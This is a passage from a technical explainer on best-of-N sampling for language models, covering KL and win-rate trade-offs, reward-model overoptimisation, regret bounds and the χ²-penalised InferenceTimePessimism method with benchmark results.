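Suppose the goal is the highest win rate over the base model at a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average of F, so this is the same optimisation problem with F in place of the score. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that the solution for continuous scores is a tilt by rank, proportional to π_ref · exp(c·F), where c sets the strength. They derive its win rate and KL divergence,

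win rate = ((c−1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1)),

KL = ((c−1)e^c + 1) / (e^c − 1) − log((e^c − 1)/c),

and compare them with those of best-of-N. The difference in win rate at equal KL is largest at N = 2, where it is still below one percentage point.

| N | KL of best-of-N | Its win rate | Highest win rate at that KL | Its coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 2.29 |
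| 10 | 1.403 | 0.909 | 0.910 | 5.26 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 50.3 |

For large N, best-of-N is almost a tilt by rank. Its weight F^(N−1) equals exp((N−1)·log F), and log F is close to F − 1 when F is near 1, as it is for nearly all of best-of-N's outputs. Matching the two KL formulas gives c ≈ N + 1 for large N. So c grows essentially linearly in N, although *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the result to approximate best-of-N during training, describes the growth as sub-linear.

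Best-of-N is near-optimal for a given KL divergence, but a user may care more about the number of draws. Beirami and colleagues compare it with a rule that keeps drawing until a response's score reaches a threshold. If a fraction w of base responses pass, the rule needs 1/w draws on average, has a KL divergence of log(1/w) and wins with probability 1 − w/2. It wins more often than best-of-N for the same average number of draws, but less often at the same KL divergence. For example, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, where the threshold rule wins 73.5%. With an average of four draws, the threshold rule wins 87.5% of the time, but its KL divergence is 1.386 nats.

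### Does best-of-N converge to the tilted distribution?

Best-of-N is close to a tilt by rank, but it isn't necessarily close to π_β, which tilts by the score itself. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-N and π_β converge as the length m grows in a simplified setting, where the model draws every token independently from the same distribution and the score is the sum of per-token scores. They set N = exp(mδ) and gave the tilted distribution a KL budget of δ nats per token. In a simulation with three possible tokens, the average token frequencies from best-of-N were already very close to those of the tilted distribution at m = 10 and N of about 3.

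Real language models choose each token based on earlier ones. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extend the result to models whose next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a score that is a sum of local contributions. They prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero.

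Under this theorem, the total divergence can still grow with length, provided it grows more slowly than m. The number of draws grows exponentially with length. At δ = 0.1, a 100-token response takes about 22,000 draws and a 500-token response about 5 × 10^21. Many rewards are also not sums of local contributions. For example, a single wrong step can make a whole proof worthless. The theorem gives a reason to expect the two methods to behave similarly, but it does not guarantee this for best-of-16 on an ordinary prompt.

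Mroueh has a bound for finite N. For scores between −M and M, with N = exp(Δ) and β chosen so that the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of Δ, the divergence of best-of-N from it is at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (exp(2M/β) − 1) · exp(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as N grows, but β must also shrink to use up the larger KL budget, which makes exp(2M/β) grow very quickly. If scores are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the bound exceeds 100,000 nats at N = 4. The bound is informative only when a mild tilt uses up the budget.

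Balasundaram and Rameshwar also work out when the two distributions are identical for a single continuous output. The weights F^(N−1) and exp(r̂/β) must be proportional, which requires

F(y) = exp((r̂(y) − b) / ((N−1)β))

for all scores up to a maximum of b. In other words, scores must thin out exponentially below their maximum, at exactly the right rate. They then apply the same reward function to a uniform choice among d discrete outputs and find, for N ≥ 4, a divergence of about N / (8(N−2)d²), which becomes negligible for a large vocabulary.

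### How much score a given KL divergence can buy

Earlier experiments on reward models found that the average score rises roughly with the square root of KL, both for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning. Mroueh shows that this curve is an upper bound for every method, determined by the distribution of scores under the base model. The main assumption is that those scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning that for some σ and every λ, the average of exp(λ(r̂ − mean)) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Roughly, very high scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

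The identity for the tilted distribution gives the result in two steps. Since KL(π ‖ π_β) can't be negative, the gain in average score of any distribution π over the base model is at most β·KL + σ²/(2β), for every positive β. Choosing the β that makes this smallest gives

gain in average score ≤ σ · √(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref)).

For best-of-N, this is at most σ·√(2(log N − (N−1)/N)), which is 1.13σ at N = 4 and 2.69σ at N = 100. If scores are normal, the actual gains are close to the bound, at 1.03σ and 2.51σ. Drawing 25 times as many samples therefore yields less than 2.5 times the gain. Mroueh points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed this bound, and that doing so requires a base model with a heavier tail of high scores. For one class of such tails, called sub-gamma, the bound has an extra term proportional to KL itself.

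For bounded scores, the square-root bound can be much too high. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) rescales scores to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as F is, and derives an upper limit of 0.5 + √(KL/2) on the average reward. At N = 4 that limit is 1.06, above the highest possible reward of 1, while the exact average is 0.80.

### Equal KL, different true gain

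These results all concern the score that the method maximises. If a faulty reward model ranks every response in reverse, best-of-4 returns the worst of four draws. Its KL divergence is still 0.636 nats and its win rate by the faulty score is 0.80, but its true win rate is 0.20.

Smaller errors in the score can also reverse a comparison. In the running example, the tilted distribution has a very slightly higher average score than best-of-10 at the same KL divergence, but its average true reward is lower (0.717 against 0.719). It also returns flawed responses more often (1.13% of the time against 1.00%). Regret measures how much a method loses through such errors, and it depends on more than KL divergence.

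KL can also fail to reflect changes that people would notice. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several methods and found that some methods with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average response length. Their KL estimates did not reflect these differences.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study how human-rated quality changes along the path of tilted distributions. For a small KL divergence d, they prove that the true gain is approximately

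A·√d + B·d, with A = √2 · (correlation of r̂ and r*) · (standard deviation of r*).

With a perfect score, the first term equals σ·√(2d), where σ is the standard deviation, so the gain initially matches Mroueh's upper bound. An imperfect score multiplies this initial gain by the score's correlation with true quality. The coefficient B depends on the quality of responses with extreme scores and on the skew of the scores, so two reward models with the same correlation can produce different curves. If B is negative, the gain begins to level off.

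The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of a set of human-rated texts and predicted the gain on the rest. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, the average gain at d = 0.10 was 0.215. The two-term formula's predictions were off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 for the square-root term alone.

Their main tests stop at d = 0.10, though some go up to 0.20, and best-of-2 already has a KL divergence of about 0.193. Only four of the 2,101 best-of-N cases they examined had a KL divergence of 0.10 or less. They also warn that the prediction doesn't automatically hold for a different rule with the same KL divergence. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used a second reward model as a stand-in for true quality. At an average KL divergence of about 0.04, the trained model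 gained 0.021, while the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence gained 0.042.

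## What does best-of-N lose when the reward model is wrong?

When the reward model is imperfect, the true quality of best-of-N's output often rises with N for a while and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern systematically. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model played the part of r*. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and ran best-of-N with the trained models. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, they found that

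gain in gold score = d · (α − β·d),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and turns negative beyond d = α/β. They settled on the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and only then tested it up to N = 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

Random noise in the score does not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose r̂ equals r* plus independent noise, with r* and the noise both normally distributed. Expected true reward then rises with the score, but only by a fraction of the score's increase, equal to the variance of r* divided by the variance of r̂. Selecting harder therefore raises expected true reward by less than it raises the score, but never lowers it. For true quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to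 responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep favouring length past the point where it helps.

Recent papers still report this pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that best-of-N in robot control also increasingly selects candidates with over-optimistic scores as N grows.

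### An upper bound on the regret

Fitted curves describe the reward models that someone has already tested. Huang and colleagues instead bound the regret for any reward model with a given squared error. Let R_max be the largest possible reward. If N is at least a constant times C · log(R_max/ε_RM), then, up to a constant factor,

regret of best-of-N ≤ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε_RM) / N + √(N · ε_RM²).

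The term with N in the denominator is the loss from failing to sample good responses, and the square-root term is the loss from selecting a response by its score when the reward model is wrong.

To derive the cost of missing good responses, imagine a selector that knows the comparator. It goes through the N draws in order and accepts a response y with probability w(y)/M, or with certainty if w(y) exceeds M, where w is the comparator's probability divided by the base model's. Accepted responses follow the comparator's distribution, except that the selector cannot reproduce the part above M times the base model's probability. That part is E_M, which is at most C/M. The selector also fails if it accepts nothing, which has probability at most exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M). Each of these shortfalls costs at most R_max per unit of probability, so for M ≥ 2C the selector loses at most

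R_max · (C/M + exp(−N/(2M))).

A larger M makes the selector match the comparator more closely but also makes it more likely to accept nothing. Setting M = N / (2·log(2R_max/ε_RM)) reduces the loss from accepting nothing to ε_RM/2. The remaining loss is 2·R_max · C · log(2R_max/ε_RM) / N, which gives the term in the theorem.

This selector cannot be run in practice because it needs the comparator's probabilities. It is useful in the proof because best-of-N, given the same draws, always returns a response that scores at least as high under r̂. Best-of-N's response can therefore have a lower true reward than the selector's only if r̂ underrates the selector's response or overrates best-of-N's.

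Underrating does little harm, because the selector's picks are distributed much like the comparator's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the selector's picks is at most about 2·√(C · ε_RM²).

Overrating is the larger danger. Since best-of-N raises no response's probability more than N-fold, the coverage of its own output distribution is at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average error on that output by √(N · ε_RM²). (The earlier formula for best-of-N's coverage, N²/(2N−1), would improve this by a factor of nearly √2, but the growth with N is the same.)

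### The best N and its price

More draws reduce the cost of missing good responses and raise the cost of trusting the score. Ignoring logarithms and constants and setting R_max = 1, the two costs are equal when C/N = ε_RM·√N. That gives

N = (C/ε_RM)^(2/3), with regret of about (C · ε_RM²)^(1/3).

With C = 4 and ε_RM = 0.01, N is about 54 and the regret of best-of-N is about 0.074. The attainable rate, √(C · ε_RM²), gives 0.02. No method can improve on that rate in general, and the pessimistic rule in the next section reaches it up to a constant factor.

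A better reward model widens the relative gap between best-of-N's regret and the attainable regret, because best-of-N's regret shrinks with ε_RM^(2/3) instead of ε_RM. If ε_RM falls to 0.001, the attainable regret falls tenfold to 0.002, but best-of-N's falls only to about 0.016.

### Why a cleverer proof would not help

Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N does lose performance at the rate of ε_RM^(2/3), so a better proof could not improve the rate.

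A fixed squared error does the most harm when it is concentrated on a set of responses with base-model probability near 1/N. Suppose r̂ overrates a set of responses with base-model probability q by an amount Δ, so that q·Δ² = ε_RM², and gives this set the top score. Best-of-N returns a member of the set with probability of about N·q, or close to 1 if N·q is large. If q is much smaller than 1/N, the draws rarely include a member of the set. If q is much larger, Δ must be small to keep the squared error fixed. When q is near 1/N, Δ is about √(N · ε_RM²) and best-of-N returns an overrated response a constant fraction of the time.

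The paper's construction uses three responses: a worthless one, a perfect one with probability 1/C, and an overrated one with probability 1/(2N). The overrated response has the highest score, but its true reward falls short of 1 by √(N · ε_RM²), or by 1 if that is smaller. With probability at least 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, at least one of the N draws is the overrated response, and best-of-N then returns it. The regret is therefore at least 0.39 times the shortfall, even if C is small.

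A small N avoids that problem but can miss good responses. To show how large this loss can be when coverage C is low, Huang and colleagues use an infinite set of responses numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. The base model gives response i a probability of 3/4^i. The comparator gives it 1/2^i up to some cutoff I, and 2^I times the base model's probability beyond that. Raising I by one doubles C∞ but adds only 1/3 to C. With I = 20, C is about 7.7 and C∞ is about a million.

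In a simplified version of their argument, only responses above rung k have a true reward of 1, and the rest have 0. The comparator produces one of these good responses with probability 2^−k, and the base model does so with probability 4^−k. With N = 2^k/2 draws from the base model, the chance that at least one is good is at most N · 4^−k, which is half the comparator's probability. The regret is therefore at least ½ · 2^−k, or 1/(4N). This bound holds for every method that selects from the draws, even if it scores them perfectly.

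If N is below ε_RM^(−2/3), the ladder gives a regret of at least ε_RM^(2/3)/4. If N is above ε_RM^(−2/3), the overrated response gives a regret of at least about 0.39 · ε_RM^(2/3). The ladder needs only about log₂(1/ε_RM) rungs, so C stays small. For example, at ε_RM = 0.01, seven rungs are enough and C is 3.3.

The theorem shows that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N does badly. So no rule that sets N from C and ε_RM alone can guarantee a better rate, but a different N may do well on any particular problem. In the three-response construction, a tenth as many draws would include the overrated response only about 5% of the time.

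Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that N both sets how far best-of-N searches and is the only limit on how much it relies on the score. Sriraman and Block regard the suboptimality as an artefact of the assumptions. In their analysis, which uses win rate, a well-tuned best-of-N is optimal.

The worst-case loss grows faster with N than the measured curves suggest. KL divergence for best-of-N is about log N − 1 at large N, so the term that lowers reward in the formula Gao and colleagues fitted grows only with log N. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, KL rises from 5.9 to 10 nats, while the worst-case factor √N grows almost eightfold.

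### When best-of-N does better

The ladder works because C∞ is much larger than C. If C∞ is itself modest, the imaginary selector can set M = C∞. It then reproduces the comparator exactly unless it accepts nothing, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially. For N of at least C∞, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor,

regret of best-of-N ≤ R_max · exp(−N/C∞) + √(N · ε_RM²).

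Setting N to about C∞ · log(R_max/ε_RM) then gives a regret of about √(C∞ · ε_RM² · log(R_max/ε_RM)), which is now proportional to ε_RM apart from the logarithmic factor. With C∞ = 4 and ε_RM = 0.01, N is 18 draws and the regret is about 0.043, or 0.02 without the logarithmic factor.

Tasks with right-or-wrong rewards are one such case. For these tasks, the best comparator is the base model restricted to correct answers, for which C and C∞ are equal.

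Huang and colleagues suspect this is why best-of-N with a tuned N did well in their experiments, since their main benchmarks all grade answers as right or wrong. They expect a larger gap under finer grading, such as checking the proof as well as the final answer. But a grade that only separates valid proofs from invalid ones is still binary, so the better rate would still apply.

The better rate also applies to some comparators on tasks with graded rewards. One example, for any true reward, is the base model restricted to its best tenth of responses, for which C and C∞ are both 10. The slower rate matters for comparators like the one on the ladder, which raise the probability of a few rare responses by a factor far above the comparator's average coverage.

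### The three kinds of response again

In the running example, where C and C∞ are both 10, the expected true reward of best-of-N has an exact formula,

0.9 · 0.999^N − 0.5 · 0.899^N.

Here 0.999^N is the chance that no draw is flawed, and 0.899^N is the chance that every draw is mediocre.

| N | Chance of returning a flawed response | Average score r̂ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.451 | 0.450 |
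| 10 | 1.0% | 0.729 | 0.719 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.897 | 0.858 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.910 | 0.814 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.963 | 0.331 |

As N grows, the reward model's average score keeps rising, but true reward peaks at N = 39. From N = 694 onwards, best-of-N is worse than a single draw.

At N = 40, the regret is 0.042. The bound for worst-case coverage, with the constants from the proof, is 0.43, about ten times as large. The bound is larger because it must also cover cases where the misjudged responses have a total probability near 1/40, so that 40 draws would often include one. The flawed responses in the example are 25 times rarer than that.

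### Why the best N is hard to know

The best N depends on how true reward varies among the highest-scoring responses to a prompt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an exact condition for the turning point. Let r*(u) be the true reward at percentile u of the score. Best-of-N's percentile has density N·u^(N−1), and setting the derivative of the expected reward with respect to N to zero gives

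∫₀¹ r*(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + N·log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/N), which is roughly 1 − 1/N, and positive above it. Raising N slightly therefore moves probability from the responses below that percentile to those above. This stops helping when the responses above are no better on average, under the weights in the integral, than those below. Solving the equation requires knowing the true reward, including at the very top of the ranking.

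Small changes to the running example shift the answer considerably. In the next table, the probability of a flawed response varies, the probability of a mediocre response changes to offset it, and everything else stays fixed.

| Probability of a flawed response | ε_RM | Best N | Expected true reward at that N | C∞ · log(1/ε_RM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 17 | 0.69 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 39 | 0.86 | 35 |
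| 0.01% | 0.01 | 60 | 0.89 | 46 |

The theorem's recommended N, in the last column, is fairly close to the best N and changes in the same direction. But using it requires knowing C∞ and ε_RM for the given prompt, and estimating a flaw rate of 0.1% takes thousands of true ratings. A wrong guess can lower the expected true reward considerably. If a user draws 39 responses to a prompt with a flaw rate of 1%, it is 0.60 instead of 0.69.

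The choice of reward model can matter more than N. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K with 8,192 draws from Mistral-7B. In relative terms, accuracy was 12% lower than with a single sample when they selected with a small OpenAssistant reward model, and 64% higher when they selected with ArmoRM.

Developers can tune N on a set of prompts with known true rewards, but this finds the best N on average, and the best N varies between prompts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) applied best-of-N to a text-to-image model, with a vision-language model choosing among the images. Averaged over all 398 prompts, accuracy was still rising at N = 32, the largest N in the main comparison, but on prompts that involved new objects it peaked at N = 20 and was 0.6 points lower by N = 32. On the hard prompts, accuracy rose until about N = 120.

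## Can a pessimistic selection rule stop extra samples from doing harm?

With best-of-N, every extra draw is another chance to select an overrated response. An alternative is to fix in advance how far the output may move from the base model, and to use extra draws only to implement that choice more accurately. Huang and colleagues developed this idea into a method, InferenceTimePessimism, in the same 2025 paper as their best-of-N theorems.

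Pessimism is a principle from offline reinforcement learning. When the data leave the value of an option uncertain, the learner judges it by the lowest value that the data allow. Here the uncertainty comes from the reward model's error. The earlier bound on that error implies that, for any response distribution π with coverage C(π),

average r* under π ≥ average r̂ under π − √(C(π) · ε_RM²),

If π often returns responses that the base model rarely writes, C(π) is large and a high average score guarantees little.

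The square root is awkward to optimise, but for any positive β it is at most β·C(π)/2 + ε_RM²/(2β), because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Therefore

average r* under π ≥ average r̂ under π − (β/2)·C(π) − ε_RM²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every π. To make the guaranteed reward as high as possible, one should therefore maximise the average score minus (β/2)·(C(π) − 1). Since C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the base model, this is a score with a χ² penalty. (The paper halves χ² in its definition and writes the penalty as β times the halved quantity.)

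### The weights that solve the problem

Let w(y) be the factor by which π multiplies the base model's probability of y. Giving y slightly more probability raises the average score at a rate of r̂(x, y) and raises the penalty at a rate of β·w(y). At the optimum, the difference between these rates must be the same number, λ, for every response that π can return. Otherwise, moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. This gives

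w(y) = max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β),

with λ chosen so that the average of w over the base model's responses is 1.

Responses that score below λ get no probability, and above λ the weight rises linearly with the score. The weight depends only on the score, so the rule doesn't penalize a response for being rare. The protection comes from a cap on the weights, which can't exceed 1 + R_max/β because λ is never below −β. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.01, a response that the base model writes once in a million times has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of being the output, however high its score.

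In the running example with β = 0.01, only good and flawed responses score above λ, so λ solves

0.1·(0.9 − λ) + 0.001·(1 − λ) = 0.01,

which gives λ = 0.802. Good responses get a weight of 9.8 and flawed ones 19.8. Multiplying by their base-model probabilities gives a 98% chance of a good response and a 2% chance of a flawed one. The expected true reward is 0.882, compared with 0.858 for best-of-N at its best N.

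The next table shows how the result depends on β, and adds the tilted distribution, which solves the same problem with a KL penalty.

| β | λ | Chance of a flawed response | True reward with χ² penalty | True reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.891 | 10.9% | 0.802 | about 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.802 | 2.0% | 0.882 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.406 | 1.2% | 0.889 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.351 | 0.6% | 0.672 | 0.850 |

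If β is too small, the rule favors the flawed responses because they score highly. If β is too large, λ falls below 0.4 and the rule can select mediocre responses again.

### How to sample from the solution

The exact λ depends on the scores of all possible responses, so InferenceTimePessimism estimates it. It draws N responses and finds the value λ̂ at which the average weight over those draws is 1. It sorts the scores and first sets λ̂ to the average score minus β, which is correct if every draw has a positive weight. If the lowest score is below that value, its weight isn't positive, so the method drops that score and solves again with the rest.

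Suppose 20 draws contain 18 mediocre responses that score 0.4 and two good ones that score 0.9. Keeping all 20 gives λ̂ = 0.45 − 0.01 = 0.44, which is above 0.4, so the method drops the mediocre responses. The two good ones must then satisfy 2·(0.9 − λ̂)/0.01 = 20, which gives λ̂ = 0.8. This lies between 0.4 and 0.9, so the search stops. Sorting takes most of the time, and the whole step takes on the order of N log N operations.

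The method then uses rejection sampling, a way to sample from one distribution by filtering draws from another. It goes through a second batch of N draws and accepts each response y with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R_max − λ̂)/β is the largest possible weight. It returns the first response it accepts.

A draw is y and passes the test with probability π_ref(y | x) · w(y)/M. This is proportional to the target probability π_ref(y | x) · w(y), so if λ̂ is exact, accepted responses follow the target distribution exactly. Summed over all responses, the probability of passing is 1/M, so an acceptance takes M draws on average. If all N draws fail, which happens with probability at most exp(−N/M), the method returns one more draw from the base model.

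In the example with β = 0.01, M is 19.8. The method accepts every flawed draw, about half of the good ones and none of the mediocre ones. Flawed responses still make up only 2% of the output because good draws are 100 times as common. With N = 100, the chance that the method accepts no draws is about 0.6%.

Estimating λ from 100 draws adds little error here. The sample usually contains 5 to 16 good responses. If it also contains no flawed ones, λ̂ is between 0.70 and 0.84, and an accepted response has a 1.5% to 2.5% chance of being flawed.

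Neither step uses the base model's probabilities, so samples and scores are enough to run the method.

### The guarantee

The penalised objective is a lower bound on true reward, apart from a constant, and this leads directly to a bound on regret. By definition, the optimal distribution has a penalised score at least as high as the comparator's. The comparator's average score falls short of its true reward by at most √(C · ε_RM²), where C is now the comparator's coverage. Putting these facts together gives, for exact sampling,

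regret ≤ √(C · ε_RM²) + β·C/2 + ε_RM²/(2β).

Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for the method as it runs, with an estimated λ and a finite number of draws. If N is at least a constant times (R_max/β) · log(R_max/(β·ε_RM)), then, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ √(C · ε_RM²) + β·C + ε_RM²/β.

The term β·C accounts for the regret caused by caution, since the penalty keeps the output from matching a comparator far from the base model. The term ε_RM²/β accounts for the regret caused by overoptimisation, which grows as the penalty weakens. The two terms are equal at β = ε_RM/√C, and the regret is then at most a constant times √(C · ε_RM²).

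By the earlier argument with hidden rewards, no method can beat ¼·√(C · ε_RM²) in the worst case. With exact sampling and the best β, the bound above is 2·√(C · ε_RM²), which is within a factor of eight of that limit. Best-of-N cannot match this rate in general, even when the user knows C and ε_RM.

In the example, the recommended β is √(0.001/10) = 0.01, the value used above. With this β, the bound on regret is 0.2, while the actual regret is 0.018. A β of about 0.05 would do slightly better, but finding it requires knowing which responses the reward model scores incorrectly.

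In practice, the user knows neither C nor ε_RM for a given prompt. A user who knows only ε_RM could set β = ε_RM. The bound then scales as C·ε_RM for every comparator at once, a factor of √C worse than the best rate.

### How many draws it takes

The ceiling on the weights explains why N must be of order R_max/β. Rejection sampling needs enough draws to accept a response with high probability, and M is at most 1 + R_max/β. Estimating λ takes a similar number, because the average of N weights is reliable only if no single draw can dominate it. The estimate can be rough, because the proof only requires the total weight under λ̂ to be between ½ and 3/2 rather than exactly 1.

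Substituting the best β gives N of about √C · R_max/ε_RM, up to a logarithmic factor. With C = 4, ε_RM = 0.01 and R_max = 1, that is 200 draws, compared with about 54 for best-of-N with N set as in its theorem. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra draws improve the rate from about 0.074 to 0.02.

The constants in the proof are far larger than needed in practice. In the running example, they imply about 59,000 draws to estimate λ, although 100 are plenty.

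Huang and colleagues show that no method can improve how the number of draws needed for a given regret depends on ε_RM. For any N up to about 1/ε_RM, every method has regret of at least about 1/N, apart from logarithmic factors, on the ladder of increasingly rare responses from the analysis of best-of-N, even though C is small. Getting the regret down to about ε_RM therefore takes about 1/ε_RM draws. Because C is small, this example doesn't settle whether the pessimistic method's extra factor of √C is necessary.

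### What happens as N grows

For a fixed β, the target distribution does not depend on N. More draws make λ̂ more accurate and make it more likely that the method accepts a response, but once it accepts one, it does not use the remaining draws. In the running example, best-of-1,000 returns a flawed response 63% of the time. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.01 still returns one about 2% of the time, whether N is 1,000 or 1,000,000.

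Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. The name is slightly too strong, because the theorem guarantees a floor on performance rather than steady improvement. As they acknowledge in a footnote, performance can start above the floor and then decline towards it. They leave this qualification out of their summary for general readers, where they write that "adding more compute never hurts quality".

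A variant used in their experiments falls back on best-of-N if it accepts nothing, and its expected true reward can decline as N grows. In the running example with β = 0.001 and an exact λ, the variant usually accepts nothing at N = 40 and falls back, which gives an expected true reward of about 0.863. As N grows, acceptances replace the fallback and the reward settles at 0.802. The expected true reward of best-of-N, by contrast, keeps falling towards zero.

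### Why a KL penalty does not give the same guarantee

The marginal penalty for raising a response's weight grows with the logarithm of the weight under the usual KL penalty, but in proportion to the weight under χ². *Best-of-Tails* therefore describes the χ² penalty as more pessimistic.

Scores can be very unreliable even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a method moves a tenth of its probability onto a response that the base model writes once in a million times. The KL divergence is only about 1.06 nats, but coverage is about 10,000, so the average error of the score can be as large as 100·ε_RM.

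*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) develops this argument for training. Its algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing the logarithm of each response's probability ratio to the base model with the ratio plus its logarithm. The added ratio supplies the χ² penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure χ² penalty can set probabilities to exactly zero, which invalidates the algebra the method relies on. With n preference pairs, the regret of χPO shrinks like √(C/n), where C is the coverage of the comparator alone. InferenceTimePessimism applies the same kind of penalty without retraining, but it needs multiple draws for every prompt.

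The 2024 paper illustrates the weakness of a KL penalty with an example that has four possible responses. The base model gives a safe response half the time, and this response has a true reward and a score of ½. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each. The reward model gives a score of 1 to the one whose true reward is 0, and a score of 0 to the one whose true reward is 1. The remaining response has a true reward and a score of 0. The reward model's mean squared error is 1/n, and the policy that always gives the safe response has coverage 2. A χ² penalty with β near 1/√n gives a regret of order 1/√n against that policy. With a KL penalty and β ≤ 1/(2·log n), the tilted distribution returns the overrated response at least as often as the safe one, so its regret does not shrink as n grows.

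In this case, raising β to 1/log n fixes the KL penalty, which then also gives a regret of about 1/√n. The paper uses a more elaborate construction to rule out every β, but a simple variation shows how tuning can fail. Suppose the base model writes three responses.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward r* | Score r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | just under 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
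| Overrated | 0.000001 | 0 | 1 |

The comparator always returns A, so C = 2. With ε_RM = 0.001, the attainable rate √(C · ε_RM²) is about 0.0014. A KL penalty must be weak enough to separate A from B, whose scores differ by only 0.05, but strong enough to keep the overrated response rare. The best β, about 0.068, gives a regret of 0.017, which is 12 times the attainable rate. With the χ² penalty and its recommended β of 0.0007, B gets no probability and the overrated response gets only 0.07%, so the regret is less than 0.0004.

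The gap between the KL and χ² penalties widens as the overrated response becomes rarer. If its probability is q and the difference between A and B is 1/log(1/q), the best regret with a KL penalty is of order 1/log(1/q), while the χ² penalty achieves regret of about √q.

KL is also expensive to sample from exactly. The tilted distribution can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R_max/β), so rejection sampling may need that many draws. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.01, this is about 10^43, against 101 for χ². The two penalties do not use β on the same scale, but the problem remains after tuning. In the running example, the best β for KL is about 0.077 and gives a true reward of 0.862. At that value exp(1/β) is still about 440,000. (The example itself would need fewer than 1,000 draws, because its rarest kind of response has probability 0.001, but most real responses are far rarer.)

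### Experiments

Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N on three sets of questions with checkable answers. These were the test questions of GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU (about 100 in each subject), and 512 questions from MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The main experiments used four base models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini. The appendix adds a fifth, Phi-3-Small. The four reward models were OASST (1.4 billion parameters), Gemma-RM, Llama-RM and ArmoRM (the largest).

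For each prompt, the researchers generated about 20,000 responses at temperature 1. They then drew 50 random subsets of N responses and ran both methods on them, using the same responses to estimate λ and to run the rejection step. For the main comparison, they fixed N at 2^13 (8,192) and reported results for InferenceTimePessimism at its best β. They gave accuracy as a percentage change relative to a single sample from the base model, so a rise from 40% to 44% correct is a 10% gain.

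On GSM8K, the weakest and the strongest reward models gave these results:

| Base model | OASST: pessimism | OASST: best-of-N | ArmoRM: pessimism | ArmoRM: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.87% | −5.61% | +12.44% | +13.12% |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.25% | −3.06% | +4.79% | +5.87% |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.20% | −4.35% | +29.66% | +30.49% |
| Mistral-7B | +4.15% | −12.10% | +53.19% | +63.69% |

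With OASST as the reward model, best-of-N did worse than a single sample for all four base models, and the pessimistic rule prevented the loss each time. With ArmoRM, best-of-N came out ahead each time.

The other tasks show a similar division. Across all 44 comparisons, InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 28, best-of-N had the higher average in 15, and one was a tie. InferenceTimePessimism led in 20 of the 22 comparisons that used the two smaller reward models, OASST and Gemma-RM, but in only 8 of the 22 that used the two larger ones.

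Most of the 44 differences could be noise. For Phi-3-Mini on MMLU with Gemma-RM, for example, the gains were 14.3% and 7.6%, but each figure has an error of more than 5 percentage points. Only six differences exceed twice their combined error. Five of them, all with OASST, favour pessimism, and the sixth is the ArmoRM result for Mistral-7B in the table.

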